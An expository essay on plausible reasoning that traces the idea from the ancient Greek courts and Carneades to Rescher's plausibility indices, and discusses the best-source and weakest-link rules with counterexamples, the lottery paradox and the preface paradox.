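# Plausible Reasoning: Weighing Inconclusive Evidence When Proof Is Unavailable

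## What plausible reasoning is

Plausible reasoning means drawing tentative conclusions from premises that are credible but not certain. People do it whenever they have to judge or act before the evidence is complete, as when a doctor settles on a diagnosis or a juror chooses between two accounts of a fight. Philosophers, logicians, lawyers and computer scientists have studied it. They disagree about how it works and even about what "plausible" means, but they agree that its conclusions are provisional. Someone can reason well this way and still be wrong, or have to withdraw a conclusion later.

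In *Probability Theory*, the physicist Jaynes describes a policeman on an apparently deserted street at night. The policeman hears a burglar alarm, sees a jeweller's shop with a broken window, and watches a masked man crawl out through it with a bag that turns out to be full of expensive jewellery. He decides at once that the man is dishonest. Few people would call him hasty, but Jaynes gives an innocent explanation that fits all the evidence. The man owns the shop. He was walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and he went in to protect his stock. If the policeman learned this, he would have to drop his conclusion, even though he was right about everything he saw and heard.

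Jaynes then varies the example. Suppose every policeman came across scenes like this one several times a night, and the masked man turned out to be innocent every time. The police would soon learn to ignore such scenes. The man, the bag and the window are the same as before, and only the policeman's past experience is different. So his conclusion depends on what he knows about burglaries in general as well as on what he sees. He would probably struggle to write down that general knowledge, most of which we call common sense.

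### Validity and monotonicity

The policeman's reasoning cannot meet the stricter standard of deductive logic. An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, given the premise "if A is true, then B is true", we can conclude that B is true if we know that A is true, and that A is false if we know that B is false. A valid argument can still have false premises, and then its conclusion may be false too. Jaynes points out that someone who is certain of the premises can be just as certain of the conclusion after a hundred valid steps, whereas in plausible reasoning the reliability of the conclusion changes from stage to stage.

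The policeman's argument is not valid, because in the masquerade story his premises are true and his conclusion is false. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that anyone who climbs masked out of a jeweller's broken window at night, carrying a bag of jewellery, is a thief. But that premise is itself only credible, and the masquerade story counts against it, so the doubt has moved from the inference to a premise. Theorists of plausible reasoning disagree about where to put the doubt. Some keep the rules of inference strict and grade how credible the premises are, while others use rules that have exceptions.

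A small zoological example from Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, has a rule with exceptions. Cephalopods are the sea animals that include octopuses, squids, cuttlefish and nautiluses. They usually lack external shells, though nautiluses have them. Nancy is a cephalopod. On this information it is reasonable to conclude that Nancy probably has no external shell. Then it emerges that Nancy is a nautilus. The conclusion has to go, and the opposite conclusion takes its place. (The new one is even valid: nautiluses have external shells, and Nancy is a nautilus.)

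Logicians describe the difference in terms of what happens when information grows. A method of inference is monotonic if adding information never removes a conclusion. Write C(X) for the set of conclusions that the method yields from a body of information X. The method is monotonic if, for any two bodies of information X and Y,

X ⊆ Y implies C(X) ⊆ C(Y),

that is, if everything in X is also in Y, then every conclusion from X is also a conclusion from Y. A method is non-monotonic if this fails for even one pair, and Nancy supplies such a pair. Let X be the original information and Y the same information with "Nancy is a nautilus" added. "Nancy probably has no external shell" belongs to C(X) and not to C(Y).

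Valid inference is monotonic, which means that adding premises never overturns a conclusion. The conclusion of a valid argument is true in every situation where the premises are true, and a further premise can only rule out some of those situations. In plausible inference, new evidence can overturn a conclusion. Billington traces this to the principle that a plausible conclusion stands if and only if the evidence for it sufficiently outweighs the evidence against it. Since later evidence may count against the conclusion, a logic that satisfies this principle must be non-monotonic.

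A conclusion is defeasible if new information can oblige a reasoner to withdraw it even though no premise was mistaken. The definition includes the last condition because people also withdraw the conclusions of valid arguments when they discover that a premise is false. Suppose someone concludes that Nancy, a cephalopod, has no external shell, and then learns that she is a nautilus, which does have one. If they started from the premise that no cephalopod has an external shell, their argument was valid but the premise was false. If they started from "cephalopods usually lack external shells", they must withdraw the conclusion but can keep the premise, which is still true.

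### Three meanings of "plausible"

Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, found that the literature on plausibility contains several concepts with a family resemblance rather than a single shared one. Welch sorts them by whether they use numbers. For comparing theories, it is more helpful to ask what the numbers, or the words that replace them, are supposed to measure. There are at least three candidates, and the policeman's conclusion does well on all of them, which is one reason the example can hide the differences between them.

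A claim may be plausible because it has reliable support. The policeman can rely on what he sees and hears, and on common knowledge about people who wear masks in shops. A claim may also be plausible because it is more likely than not: most people who leave a jeweller's by the window at night are stealing. Billington has roughly this in mind when he says that words such as "usually", "typically" and "probably" share a property. He describes it in terms of either frequency (the thing is true more often than not) or evidence (the case for it outweighs the case against). Finally, a claim may be plausible because it is a good explanation. A burglary accounts for the alarm, the window, the mask and the bag together, while the innocent story needs a party, a forgotten key and a stone that happened to hit the window at the wrong time.

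A claim can be more likely than not, well vouched for, or the best explanation available without being all three. A fair die has a five in six chance of not showing a 1 on the next roll, but the claim that it won't show a 1 explains nothing. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, both claims are well vouched for, but at most one can be more likely than not. A detective who puts the chances of three suspects being guilty at 40, 30 and 30 per cent may rightly regard the first suspect's guilt as the best explanation available, but should still think it more likely false than true.

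The differences also affect what counts as plausible reasoning. Billington requires that a conclusion contain no more information than its premises, so he excludes abductive inference, the step from some facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. The argumentation theorist Walton, in *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments* (2001), classes abductive inference as a special and very common kind of plausible reasoning. Billington's definition covers the policeman if he is applying a rule of thumb about masked men and broken windows, but not if he is looking for the best explanation of what he sees.

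Theories of plausible reasoning differ in what they measure as well as in their rules. Some measure how reliable a claim's source is, others how likely the claim is, and others how well it explains the facts. When two theories grade the same claim differently, it may be because they measure different things.

### From the Greek courts to Rescher

The standard ancient example is an assault case. Two men have fought, there were no other witnesses, and the smaller man is accused of starting it. In Walton's retelling, the smaller man asks the jury whether it is plausible that someone so small and weak would attack someone so much bigger. A juror who imagines himself in the smaller man's place can see the force of this, since he would expect a painful beating. The larger man replies that he is so visibly stronger that he knew how bad an attack would look in court, and asks whether it is plausible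 that he would have started a fight. Plato credits the example to the sophist Tisias, and Aristotle credits it to Corax, another sophist of the fifth century BC.

Both arguments carry some weight, and both are defeasible. If the smaller man turned out to be an experienced boxer, his argument would lose most of its force. The two conclusions cannot both be true, because only one of the men started the fight. Walton takes the case to show that a claim and its denial can both be plausible, and that plausibility therefore differs from probability. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so if it is 80 per cent probable that the larger man started the fight, it is only 20 per cent probable that the smaller man did. Following Rescher, Walton explains the difference by saying that plausibility is relative to the body of evidence on one side of a dispute.

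The example supports a distinction between plausibility and probability less strongly than it seems to, because probabilities also depend on the evidence considered. Given only the sizes of the two men, it may be improbable that the smaller one attacked. Given only that the larger man foresaw how things would look in court, it may be improbable that he attacked. Because these probabilities are based on different evidence, they don't have to add up to 1. They do once a juror puts all the evidence together, as jurors must before reaching a verdict. The example shows that one-sided arguments can make opposite conclusions look good, but it doesn't settle whether plausibility is something other than probability.

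An older complaint about this style of argument appears in Plato's *Phaedrus*. In Socrates' version of the example, the weak man is brave and has beaten and robbed a strong coward. Tisias advises him to prove that the two of them were alone and then ask how a weak man like him could have assaulted a strong man like that. The argument is plausible, but the speaker knows its conclusion is false. Socrates also attributes to Tisias the view that the probable is whatever most people think. If plausibility were only that, an argument could be perfectly plausible and give nobody any reason to believe its conclusion.

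The Stoics held that some impressions are so clear and distinct that they could not be false, and that a wise person builds all knowledge on these. Members of Plato's Academy offered dreams, illusions and identical twins as counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), the Stoics then objected that without such impressions people would have no basis for action or inquiry. Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, answered that persuasive impressions are basis enough. An impression may simply appear true. It is more plausible if it also fits with other things that appear true, and more plausible still if someone has tested it.

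Walton repeats a classic example in which a man sees a coil of rope in a dimly lit room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He looks back, notices that it has not moved, and begins to think it is a rope. But snakes sometimes lie still, so he prods it with a stick. If it still does not move, he can be fairly confident that it is a rope, but never completely confident, since on Carneades' account no amount of checking removes every chance of error. How much checking is worth doing depends on the time available and what is at stake, so it is reasonable for the man to jump before checking when he might be about to step on a snake.

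It is unclear whether Carneades believed any of this. He wrote nothing, and Barnes (1998) reports in *Carneades (214–129 BC)* that even Carneades' immediate followers disputed how to reconcile the grades of plausibility with his scepticism. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, raises the possibility that he offered the whole theory only for the sake of argument in his debate with the Stoics. Scholars also disagree about how to translate his key term, *pithanon*. Some prefer "persuasive" or "convincing", while Cicero's Latin version gave English the word "probable". The choice matters because an impression can persuade someone without being likely to be true, which was the problem with Tisias.

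Walton traces the idea from Carneades to John Locke and Jeremy Bentham, and through them into the Anglo-American law of evidence. In Locke's story, a Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that in cold weather the water in his country grew so hard that an elephant could walk on it. This clashed with everything the king had experienced, so he wrongly concluded that the ambassador was lying. He relied entirely on his own experience and gave no weight to the testimony of a witness who was well placed to know.

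The mathematician George Pólya, who published *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* in 1954, considerably influenced the modern literature. Mathematicians need plausible reasoning even though they have proofs, because they have to guess a theorem before they can prove it. Pólya described patterns in the evidence that makes such guesses more or less credible. Jaynes names Pólya as the original source of many of his own ideas, and agrees with him that even a pure mathematician relies on inconclusive reasoning most of the time.

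In *Plausible Reasoning* (1976), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed grading claims by the reliability of their sources. According to Welch, he designed the theory for people whose information is imperfect or conflicting. Rescher counts anything that supports a claim as a source, including people, the senses, memory, common knowledge and principles such as simplicity. A claim's plausibility index is its grade, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

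## Plausibility as the standing of a claim's sources

Rescher bases a claim's plausibility index on the reliability of its sources. Suppose a printed timetable lists a train at 9.14, while a passenger vaguely remembers that it leaves at 9.40. The first claim gets the higher grade because timetables are more reliable than vague memories. This grading doesn't require judging whether 9.14 is a likely time for a train.

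A reviewer signing as A.S.C., writing about *Plausible Reasoning* together with Rescher's *Dialectics* (1977), quotes a passage on how plausibility differs from probability. Plausibility ranks claims by an external standard, the standing of the sources or principles that support them, so the plausibility index measures how reliable that support is. Probability, by contrast, weighs alternatives against one another by the content of the considerations that support each.

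Rescher's sources include witnesses, the senses and principles such as simplicity. Welch's list of them also includes oral tradition, conjecture, inference and the principle of uniformity. Conjecture presumably gets a low rating. Principles are unusual sources because they don't make claims themselves, but in *Epistemology* (2003), Rescher explains how uniformity can support a claim. If all the cases examined so far fit a pattern, a claim that extends the pattern to new cases is more plausible than one that breaks it, and a more extensive pattern makes the claim more plausible. He treats simplicity similarly, as a sign that a hypothesis is plausible, without supposing that nature itself is simple.

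These principles make plausibility harder to distinguish from probability. A newspaper can be reliable whatever today's report is about, but we have to look at a hypothesis's content to tell whether simplicity favours it. Rescher also names the strength of the confirming evidence as a ground of plausibility, alongside the authority of sources and the inductive principles, and this is close to what many people mean by probability. He adds that giving up a highly plausible claim would force large changes in the rest of what we accept. So equating plausibility with the reliability of the source fits the core of his theory, the part with definite rules, better than it fits everything he says on the subject.

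### The best-source rule

When several sources vouch for the same claim, the claim normally takes the rating of the best one. In Welch's example, three sources with reliability ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 support a claim, and its index is 0.7. In symbols, if the sources s₁, …, sₙ vouch for a claim P, and r(s) is the rating of a source s, then

plausibility(P) = max{r(s₁), …, r(sₙ)}.

Removing the two weaker sources would leave the index at 0.7, while removing the best one would lower it to 0.5. Averaging the three ratings would give about 0.47, and a claim with one good source would then lose standing whenever a poor source agreed with it. Taking the maximum avoids that result, but it also means that agreement among sources adds nothing to a claim's standing, which is harder to accept.

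The formula includes only the sources that vouch for P, not those that vouch for its denial.

### A claim and its denial

Suppose a harbour pilot remembers that the ferry ran last Monday, and the ferry's engineer remembers that it did not. Each man's memory has a rating of 0.8. By the best-source rule, "the ferry ran" has an index of 0.8 because the pilot vouches for it, and "the ferry did not run" has the same index because the engineer vouches for that. Each index is the highest rating in a separate list of sources, so the two need not add up to any fixed total.

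The probabilities of the two claims, by contrast, must add up to 1. Suppose each man is right about such things 80 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and before hearing from them we thought it as likely as not that the ferry ran. The chance that the ferry ran, with the pilot right and the engineer wrong, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. The chance that it did not run, with the pilot wrong and the engineer right, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.08. Since these chances are equal, each claim has a probability of 0.5 given the two reports.

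If the engineer's reliability falls to 0.6, the two products become 0.16 and 0.06, and the probability that the ferry ran rises to 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73. The claim's plausibility index stays at 0.8 because, unlike the probability, it does not depend on the strength of the opposing testimony.

The case of the two fighters left open whether plausibility differs from probability, because each man's argument used only part of the evidence. Here both grades use all the testimony and still add up to 1.6, so Rescher's index, at least, is not a probability. Rescher (1992) insists in *Response* that plausibilities, like probabilities, should be assessed against all the background information, so he cannot explain the 1.6 by saying that each grade rests on one side's evidence. The grades add up to more than 1 because the index records the best support for a claim and leaves out the opposing evidence.

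The indices are sometimes useful because they reflect the quality of the sources. If two drunks had disagreed about the ferry, each with a rating of 0.1, the probabilities would again be equal, but both indices would be 0.1. Two high indices indicate a conflict between good sources, which is worth investigating, and two low ones indicate a lack of good information. But someone deciding whether to bet that the ferry ran needs to know that the chances are even, and he would be misled if he read an index of 0.8 as a probability.

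On Billington's approach, by contrast, a claim and its denial cannot both be plausible. He requires that an acceptable method of proof never yield two conclusions that contradict each other, either directly or when combined with the known facts. This fits his practice of weighing the evidence for a conclusion against the evidence on the other side, since the evidence cannot favor both sides at once. Three conclusions, however, can each be plausible even if they cannot all be true. If one of three equally likely raffle tickets has won, it is plausible that the winner is 1 or 2, that it is 2 or 3, and that it is 1 or 3, though only two of these can be true. Billington holds that any plausible method able to prove "or" statements must allow such trios.

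Rescher gives another argument for distinguishing plausibility from probability. Suppose we accept as true every claim with a probability above 0.8. For each face of a fair die, the claim that it will not come up has a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. We would have to accept all six claims, which together imply that no face will come up. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises for any threshold short of certainty in a lottery with enough tickets. Rescher concludes that high probability cannot entitle us to accept a factual claim.

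The argument counts against accepting every claim whose probability is above a threshold, but the same policy would fail for plausibility. With a threshold of 0.75, we would have to accept both that the ferry ran and that it did not. Rescher avoids this by treating well-supported claims as candidates for acceptance rather than as accepted truths. A defender of probability could treat highly probable claims the same way, and Rescher partly agrees, since he allows probabilities to support presumptions, which are claims that stand until someone gives a sufficient reason against them. In his example, a group consists of two young women, one older woman, one young man and one older man. If we are asked about the age of a person picked at random, we may presume that the person is young, since three of the five are. If we are asked about the person's sex, we may presume that the person is female,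 for the same reason. But we may not presume that the person is a young woman, since only two of the five are. Rescher concludes that such presumptions belong to particular questions and that we cannot simply combine them.

### The formal conditions

Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, counts six formal rules on page 15 of Rescher's 1976 book, and his discussion relies on these provisions:

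- **Scale.** Every claim under assessment has an index from 0 to 1. A claim with an index of 1 is totally reliable. An index of 0 means that a claim has no useful plausibility, which is different from its being certainly false.
- **Consequence.** If some mutually consistent claims together entail another claim, the latter is at least as plausible as the least plausible of them. (This is the weakest-link rule.)
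- **Compatibility.** The claims under assessment must be logically compatible and "materially consonant with one another".

Rescher's later writings contain three more principles, though not as a list. In his 1992 reply to Walton, he assumes that a logical truth such as "the ferry ran or it did not" has an index of 1. In *Epistemology*, he says that claims can contradict each other and still both be plausible, and that the presumption among rival claims favours the most plausible, if there is one.

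The compatibility condition requires claims to be materially consonant, meaning compatible with each other and with certain fundamental facts. For example, the claims that someone was in Paris at noon and in Sydney five minutes later are logically consistent, but they conflict with the facts about travel. Walton complains that Rescher never says which facts count as fundamental, so it is hard to tell when the condition has been met.

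It is also unclear which claims the condition covers. In Walton's account, it covers every claim in the set under assessment. On that reading, Rescher could not assign 0.8 to both claims about the ferry, or grade any two claims that conflict, though conflicting claims are the ones he most wants to grade. The consequence condition is further evidence against this reading. It applies only to mutually consistent claims, a restriction that would be unnecessary if every set of graded claims were already consistent.

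On a narrower reading, the condition covers only claims with an index of 1, which fits the rest of the theory much better. When two claims with lower indices conflict, a reasoner can give up the less plausible one, or look for a better source if they are tied. But a claim with an index of 1 is totally reliable, and at least one of two contradictory claims is false, so only claims that can all be true together can have an index of 1.

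### What the grades are for

Rescher uses the grades mainly to choose between conflicting claims. He distinguishes two ways of acquiring beliefs. One is to start from a few claims that are true beyond reasonable doubt and infer others from them. The other is to start with too many claims, all plausible but some in conflict, and discard some until the rest deserve acceptance. Plausible reasoning, as he understands it, belongs to the second way and aims at the most defensible position.

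Rescher calls the claims at the start "data". A datum in his sense is a candidate for truth, a claim that we accept as true if nothing conflicts with it, whereas data in ordinary usage are things we already know. In his example, one person reports that twenty-five people attended a meeting and another reports that fifteen did. Both reports are data. If we had only the first, and nothing else conflicted with it, we would accept that twenty-five people attended. Since the two reports conflict, we must reject at least one, and the grades help us decide which.

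A claim needs little to be a candidate. There must be some ground for it beyond the mere possibility that it is true, but it need not be probable. Rescher compares the data to the runners in a race, which more than one person could win but not everyone in the world could. He assumes that the truth lies somewhere within the range that all the relevant data cover, though he would not vouch for any one of them. This is a substantial assumption. If forty people were at the meeting and both witnesses miscounted, comparing their reports would not reveal the true number.

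Rescher also uses the data in his coherence theory of truth, which says we should judge claims by how well they fit together. Critics of such theories point out that false claims can fit together too. Bertrand Russell observed that an imaginative enough novelist could invent a past for the world that fit everything we know but was quite different from the real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most influential coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, and Rescher's truth-candidates are one version of this. On his view, we should accept claims because they fit the data, and a novelist's inventions are not data because no source vouches for them.

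Rescher argues that we can assert a claim as a datum without asserting that it is true, since we do something similar whenever we call a claim possible or probable. The reviewer of his *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* (2006) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that there is no special property of being "presumptively true". A claim is true or it isn't, and only our taking it to be true is presumptive. The reviewer seems to be right, but Rescher loses little if he says instead that we provisionally take the claim to be true. The reviewer's more serious objection is that experiences can be illusions, so a set of claims may fit together, and fit all our experience, and still be false. Rescher can reject a novelist's consistent story because no data support it, but he can't use data to rule out a consistent set of errors that all come from well-rated sources.

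### Where the ratings come from

The best-source rule requires ratings but provides no way to obtain them. If the pilot's rating is wrong, the index of every claim that depends on his word is wrong too.

The natural way to rate a source is to check how often it has been right. Schlechta (2018), in *A Reliability Theory of Truth*, assigns reliability to agents and messages as well as to theories, so a source that proves unreliable counts for less in future. But to find out whether the pilot was right about past sailings, we have to consult the harbour log, which is another source that needs a rating. We can trust the log while we check the pilot, and later check the log against something else. But we cannot check all our sources at once, because we would have nothing left to check them against.

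The problem is worst for principles such as simplicity and uniformity. Rescher holds that experience can vindicate them after the event, but he admits, as a review of *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* notes, that this looks circular, because we need those same principles to draw conclusions from experience. He replies that the justification is practical. We adopt such principles because we can't achieve our aims without them, or can't achieve them as well, and we keep the ones that work. In *Epistemology* he adds the historical argument that astrology, numerology and the reading of entrails once competed with scientific methods, and that science won because it was better at predicting and controlling nature.

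The reviewer objects that a belief about which principles work best needs evidence like any other belief. The reviewer adds that if simpler theories are no more likely to be true than complex ones, a preference for simplicity may make science more convenient without making it a source of knowledge. Rescher can fairly reply that any account of knowledge must start somewhere, and that a method with a record of successful predictions is a better place to start than most. But even if that is right, the record supports only a rough ranking, with careful observation well above oracles, and gives no reason to rate memory at 0.7 instead of 0.6.

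Rescher faces a dilemma over what the ratings mean. If a rating of 0.8 means that a source is right four times out of five, it is a frequency, and we could use it to calculate probabilities, as we did for the ferry. It would be odd to know that the chances were even and still attach much importance to an index of 0.8. If the rating is not a frequency, it is unclear what the number means. The rating for simplicity can hardly be a frequency, since nobody has counted how often the simpler claim has turned out to be true.

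### Whether the numbers mean more than an order

Perhaps the numbers only rank the sources. Rescher describes plausibility as a matter of more or less, and Walton calls it a qualitative comparison of claims rather than a numerical calculus. The rules support this interpretation, because the best-source rule picks the largest number and the weakest-link rule the smallest, whatever the distances between them. If sources graded 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 were regraded 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99, the best-source rule would still take the claim's grade from the third. On this interpretation, a claim graded 0.8 is more plausible than one graded 0.4, but it would be a mistake to call it twice as plausible.

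If the theory multiplied grades, the distances between them would matter. For example, 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.36, which is greater than 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. If the 0.6 rises to 0.8 and the 0.5 to 0.7, the four grades stay in the same order, but the second product becomes 0.56, which is larger than the first.

Other formal theories need only an ordering. According to *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency* (2013), possibilistic logic, which grades how possible or certain claims are, uses only the ordering of its numbers, while probabilistic logic depends on measuring and counting. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) uses no numbers, only a relation that ranks some premises as more reliable than others. Welch describes a still more permissive approach, in which the grades can be words such as "low", "medium" and "high", and some pairs of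 grades may have no ranking at all. That may be more honest than a scale from 0 to 1, which forces a reasoner to decide whether a good memory ranks above, below or level with the principle of simplicity, even though there may be no answer.

Rescher can accept most of this, and his rules for grading single claims would still work. Conflicts between claims could be a problem, because Rescher says we should resolve them by preserving as much plausibility as possible. Suppose we can restore consistency either by giving up one claim with an index of 0.6 or by giving up two with indices of 0.4. If "as much as possible" refers to a total, we should give up the single claim and lose 0.6 instead of 0.8. But if the numbers only rank the claims, their total is meaningless, and Rescher needs another way to compare the two losses. He could protect the most plausible claim first, which would mean giving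 up the two weaker ones.

### Reliable about what?

A single rating for each source ignores that sources are more reliable on some subjects than on others. In an example from *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, sight is more reliable than hearing for locating an object in daylight. In the dark the ranking may well be reversed, and hearing is more reliable for judging the pitch of a note in any light.

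This matters especially for expert opinion. Johnson and Blair (1992), in *Introduction*, describe *Plausible Reasoning* as an account of appeals to authority, which in their view fit neither the standard model of deduction nor that of straightforward inductive evidence. Expertise is also limited to a domain, so a heart surgeon may know very little about tax. A 1977 review of *Plausible Reasoning* in *Dialogue* refers readers to an article by John Woods and Douglas Walton for an analysis of appeals to authority that takes the expert's domain into account.

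Rescher could reply by rating each source separately for each subject. The surgeon might get 0.9 on hearts and 0.3 on tax. Rescher's wording allows for this, since he says that a source's reliability depends on whether it is well informed or otherwise in a position to make good claims. The best-source rule would work as before, with r(s) replaced by the rating of s on the subject of the claim.

It is less clear how finely to divide the subjects. The surgeon may be better on valves than on arteries, and better on common valve defects than on rare ones. Each division makes the rating more relevant to the claim but leaves fewer past cases to base it on. If every claim were its own subject, the surgeon would have no record on any of them, and we would have to judge the claim itself to rate her on it. The index is therefore useful only if the subjects are broad enough for her to have a record.

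## The weakest-link rule for linked premises

A source's rating settles the grade of the claims it vouches for. But many of the claims people argue about have no source of their own, because someone has inferred them from other claims, and they need grades too. Rescher's consequence condition sets a lower limit on such a grade. Write pl(A) for the plausibility index of a claim A. If A₁, …, Aₙ are mutually consistent and together entail B, then

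pl(B) ≥ min{pl(A₁), …, pl(Aₙ)}.

In one of Walton's examples, Arlene wants to convince Lester that Nasir is a Christian. She argues that Nasir went to church, and that if he went to church, he is a Christian. This is a linked argument, since neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. Suppose Lester gives the first premise a plausibility of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Under the weakest-link rule, he should give the conclusion a plausibility of 0.3 or higher.

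Walton defends the rule by describing what a critic does. Lester, who doubts the conclusion, can resist Arlene's argument by rejecting just one premise, so he picks the one that is easiest to reject. Arlene can therefore expect to persuade him only as far as her weakest premise allows. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (2025), trace the rule back through Rescher to Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil.

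The limit does not depend on the number of premises. It is 0.9 whether there are two premises at 0.9 or two hundred, and a long chain of valid steps loses no more plausibility than a short one. Most of the dispute about the rule concerns this feature.

### The grade of a conjunction

For a claim of the form "A and B", the condition fixes the grade exactly. Walton repeats Rescher's proof, which needs only that A and B are consistent with each other:

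1. "A and B" entails A, so pl(A) ≥ pl(A and B).
2. "A and B" entails B, so pl(B) ≥ pl(A and B).
3. From lines 1 and 2, min{pl(A), pl(B)} ≥ pl(A and B).
4. The two premises A and B together entail "A and B", so pl(A and B) ≥ min{pl(A), pl(B)}.
5. From lines 3 and 4, pl(A and B) = min{pl(A), pl(B)}.

So a conjunction of two claims is exactly as plausible as the less plausible one. We can extend this result to any number of claims by repeating the argument, provided the claims are all consistent together.

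Consistency matters in line 4. The pilot says the ferry ran, the engineer says it did not, and both claims have an index of 0.8. If the condition applied to inconsistent premises, "the ferry ran and did not run" would also get 0.8.

### A floor for the conclusion

In most other cases the rule sets only a minimum, and the conclusion may be much more plausible than the weakest premise. Walton drops the words "at least" in one of his statements of the rule, and Rescher objects. Any claim R with a very low index entails "R or not R", a logical truth with an index of 1, so the conclusion of a valid argument isn't always as implausible as its weakest premise.

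The same thing happens with ordinary claims. Suppose someone vaguely remembers that the ferry ran last Tuesday, and the memory has a rating of 0.3. The rule then gives the conclusion that the ferry ran at least once last week a floor of 0.3. If the harbour log, rated 0.9, records a sailing on Thursday, that raises the floor to 0.9. The argument from memory is still valid but weak, and it no longer affects the floor.

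A conclusion can be more plausible than the weakest premise of an argument for it, even if the argument itself is, as people often say, only as strong as that premise. Walton comes close to confusing the argument's strength with the conclusion's plausibility when he writes that a respondent can never rationally rate the conclusion above the weakest premise. Lester can rationally do so if he has some other reason to think that Nasir is a Christian, such as having attended Nasir's baptism.

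If a consistent claim entails A, the condition means that the claim can be no more plausible than A. A conjunction entails both its members, so it can be no more plausible than either of them. "The ferry ran at least once last week" does not entail that the ferry ran on Tuesday, so doubts about Tuesday put no ceiling on its plausibility.

### The basketball star and the coin

In Walton's first counterexample, there is good evidence that a man called Jones is less than five feet tall, and other good evidence that he is an All-Star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers. Each claim is highly plausible, and they don't contradict each other. By the rule, it should be just as plausible that both are true. Walton thinks this is plainly implausible, because successful forwards have to be fairly tall.

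Rescher replies that his theory requires us to assess every claim on all the background information. Walton's example uses one part of the evidence to assess Jones's height and another to assess his career. Rescher argues that if both claims were still highly plausible on all the evidence, the claim that combines them would be too.

For two premises this is nearly right, even if we measure plausibility by probability. Suppose the probabilities of A and B, on the same evidence, are a and b. The chance that at least one is false is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so the chance that both are true is at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Dubois and Prade give the same bound for a probabilistic inference from two uncertain premises. If each claim about Jones has a probability of 0.9 on all the evidence, the probability of both is at least 0.8. A reader who still finds a five-foot All-Star incredible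 must therefore give at least one of the claims a probability below 0.9.

Rescher's reply fits badly with his own way of grading claims. Suppose a medical record gives Jones's height, the team's official roster gives his position, and both sources are rated 0.9. By the best-source rule, each claim has an index of 0.9, whatever the other document contains. To answer Walton, Rescher needs the evidence for one claim to lower the other's index, but the best-source rule doesn't allow this. He would do better to add a third claim, that no All-Star forward is less than five feet tall. The three claims are inconsistent, so he could treat the case as a conflict among plausible claims and decide which to reject.

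The second counterexample is harder to answer. The premises are that a fair coin will land heads on the first flip and that it will land heads on the second. Each has a probability of 0.5. The rule gives 0.5 to the claim that both flips will be heads, but the probability of that is 0.25. With ten flips, the rule still gives 0.5, while the probability that all ten are heads is about 0.001. Appealing to the whole of the evidence doesn't help, because we have already used all the evidence there is about the coin. Rescher doesn't discuss the coin in his reply.

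He could have objected that the case isn't about plausibility in his sense, because the 0.5 is a probability and no source vouches for heads. But the same problem arises when there is a source. Suppose the harbour pilot remembers that the ferry ran on each of the last ten Mondays, and his memory has a rating of 0.8. By the rule, "the ferry ran on all ten Mondays" also has an index of 0.8. If the rating means that he is right four times out of five, and his mistakes are independent, the chance that he is right about all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Someone who has to rely on all ten would badly overestimate his chances if he treated the index as a probability.

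Walton suggests that Rescher may have added the compatibility condition, with its appeal to fundamental facts, to deal with such exceptions. The condition could exclude the claims about Jones only if "forwards are tall" counted as a fundamental fact. But that is a generalisation with possible exceptions, and if such generalisations counted, the condition would also exclude surprising combinations that are true. It can't exclude the coin case, since two heads in a row are compatible with every fact about coins. On the narrower reading, which covers only claims with an index of 1, the condition applies to neither case.

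### The lottery and the preface

Billington rejects the conjunction rule for his own logic, using the example of a lottery with three tickets and exactly one winner. Tickets 1 and 2 are each likely to lose, since each has a two in three chance of losing. But both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which has a one in three chance. He concludes that a logic of the plausible must not let us join plausible claims freely.

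In this three-ticket lottery, Rescher's rule prevents us from grading a ticket's losing above its winning. Suppose that "ticket 1 will lose" has index x, and that the same claim about each of the other two tickets also has index x because we have no reason to treat them differently. The claim that exactly one ticket will win is a fact, so its index is 1. Together with the claims that tickets 1 and 2 will lose, it entails that ticket 3 will win. These premises are consistent, so "ticket 3 will win" has an index of at least x, which is also the index of "ticket 3 will lose". The same argument applies with a million tickets, although each ticket is then 999,999 times as likely to lose as to win.

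Rescher could deny that a bare probability gives a claim any plausibility index, and his treatment of presumptions suggests that he should. If he graded "the person is young" and "the person is female" on his plausibility scale, the consequence condition would give "the person is a young woman" the lower of the two grades. His ban on combining such presumptions would then be pointless.

Billington does allow us to join a plausible claim to a fact. If it is a fact that the lottery takes place on Friday, and plausible that ticket 1 will lose, then it is plausible that both are true, because the conjunction is true whenever the plausible claim is. Rescher's rule gives the same result, since the minimum of 1 and x is x. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, lists a weakened conjunction rule that is safe for probabilities and makes much the same exception.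 It requires that one of the two conclusions follow even from the evidence combined with that conclusion's own denial, which for probabilities means that the conclusion must be certain. The disagreement is therefore about joining claims that are both in doubt.

Rescher's argument about the die is a small version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg presented in 1959 with a million tickets. If we accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and then join these claims, we accept that no ticket will win. Kyburg blamed the joining and called the insistence on it "conjunctivitis". He pointed out that if we instead accepted only what is certain, we would have almost no beliefs about the world.

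Makinson found a related puzzle in 1964 while reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics as a graduate student. In the preface, the author took responsibility for the errors that must surely remain. Yet he presumably believed each statement in the book, or he would have taken it out. His beliefs could not all be true, but Makinson argued that he was rational to hold them. It may therefore be irrational to believe that every statement in a book is true, even when it is rational to believe each one.

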